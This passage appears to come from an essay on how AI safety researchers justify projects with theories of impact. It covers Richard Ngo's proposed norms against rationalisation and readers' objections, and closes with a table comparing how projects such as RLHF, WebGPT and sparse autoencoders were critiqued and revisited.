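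**chance of finding an excuse = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ**

If each scenario for a useless project independently has a 10 percent chance of seeming convincing, an author who considers 20 scenarios has an 88 percent chance of finding at least one that does. A written theory is then very weak evidence. Suppose half of all proposed projects are useful, and 95 percent of the useful ones and 88 percent of the useless ones come with a convincing theory. A convincing theory then raises the chance that a project is useful from 50 percent to only 52 percent.

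A good critic helps much more. If the critic then approves 80 percent of the useful projects and 30 percent of the useless ones, a project that passes has a 74 percent chance of being useful. These numbers are invented, but they show why demanding a document achieves little by itself. Naming one scenario in advance also helps, because the author can't later switch to another that happens to suit the project.

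When a theory of impact rests on a counterfactual, a critic has the same difficulty as its author, because nobody can rerun 2022 without ChatGPT. Ngo compares arguments about marginal effects to an investor who admits that the market is in a bubble but promises to sell just before it bursts. Keeping that promise requires predicting what other investors will do while they try to predict the same thing. Similarly, alignment researchers at three companies each reasoned that somebody else would build a chatbot.

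Ngo therefore proposes a stricter norm, under which people assume that an appeal to a counterfactual that is very hard to evaluate is a rationalisation unless the person making it has shown a lot of integrity. He would accept such an appeal from, for example, someone who could be relied on to report an employer's misconduct or criticise a boss's harmful research plan.

A reader replied that reasoning about counterfactuals is hard and rationalisation is probably common, but that there is no great alternative. The reader preferred that people earnestly try to work out the effects of their actions, and thought that norms strict enough to stop every rationalisation would demand too much conformity and exclude too many good projects. Ngo answered that people whose strategy has failed should find another or "go sit on a beach somewhere". The reader thought the community's work did more good than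 harm, so following this advice would make things worse.

The reader is right that nobody can avoid counterfactuals entirely. Doing nothing also has effects, and Ngo's preference for deep scientific research by people of integrity relies on a prediction that such research will turn out well. Integrity is also hard to judge. Ngo considers criticism of powerful people good evidence of it, but as another reader told him, his contrarian essays have won him considerable status, and a newcomer may never have had a chance to defy anyone.

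Ngo also suggests choosing as though many people will make the same choice. Someone tempted to join a careless company to limit the damage would imagine every safety-minded person doing so. But one commenter imagined every safety-minded person leaving and concluded that the people who remained would build AI with less care. People who follow the rule consider more than their own small contribution, but they still have to judge which of these outcomes is worse.

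Another participant shares the fear of self-deception but draws the opposite lesson. The more they worry about rationalisation, the more they prefer standard methods that others can check, such as economics, logic and experiments. This seems a better response than presuming bad faith. A short list of fixed questions leaves an author less room for evasion than a free-form essay about the future, although InstructGPT shows that an author could answer them all honestly and still carry on with the research.

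### What each project lacked

People can have a theory of impact without writing it down. They can write it down without letting a critic test it, and they can answer the critic and never look at the theory again. The main cases differ in how far they got:

| Effort | Had a theory | Wrote it down at the time | A critic tested it | Someone revisited it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | Yes | Yes | Critics objected, with little effect | Christiano, after ChatGPT |
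| WebGPT | Yes | Unclear | A colleague objected, with no effect | No known public review |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | Yes | Partly | Christiano objected inside OpenAI, by Ngo's account | No known public review |
| Small changes to images | Yes, as a toy problem | Yes | Yes, in 2018 | A few researchers, while most carried on |
| Sparse autoencoders at DeepMind | Yes, with a gap between lower error and safety | Partly | Outside critics, then the team itself | The team, within about 17 months |
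| SWE-bench Verified | Yes | Yes | No known test of its effect on releases | OpenAI, but mainly for accuracy |

Each of these efforts had at least a partial theory of impact, and most had a critic. But usually no critic could stop or redirect the work, and nobody had to compare the theory with events on a set date.

A demand for written theories alone would probably have made little difference to WebGPT, because the colleagues who ignored the objection already knew the project's argument. With RLHF, a dated promise to review the plan might have moved Christiano to other work sooner, but OpenAI would still have had a method that its customers liked. The demand might have achieved the most in research on small changes to images. Conference reviewers could have rejected any paper that claimed to improve security without naming a realistic attacker, which would have forced researchers to change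 the problem or drop the claim.
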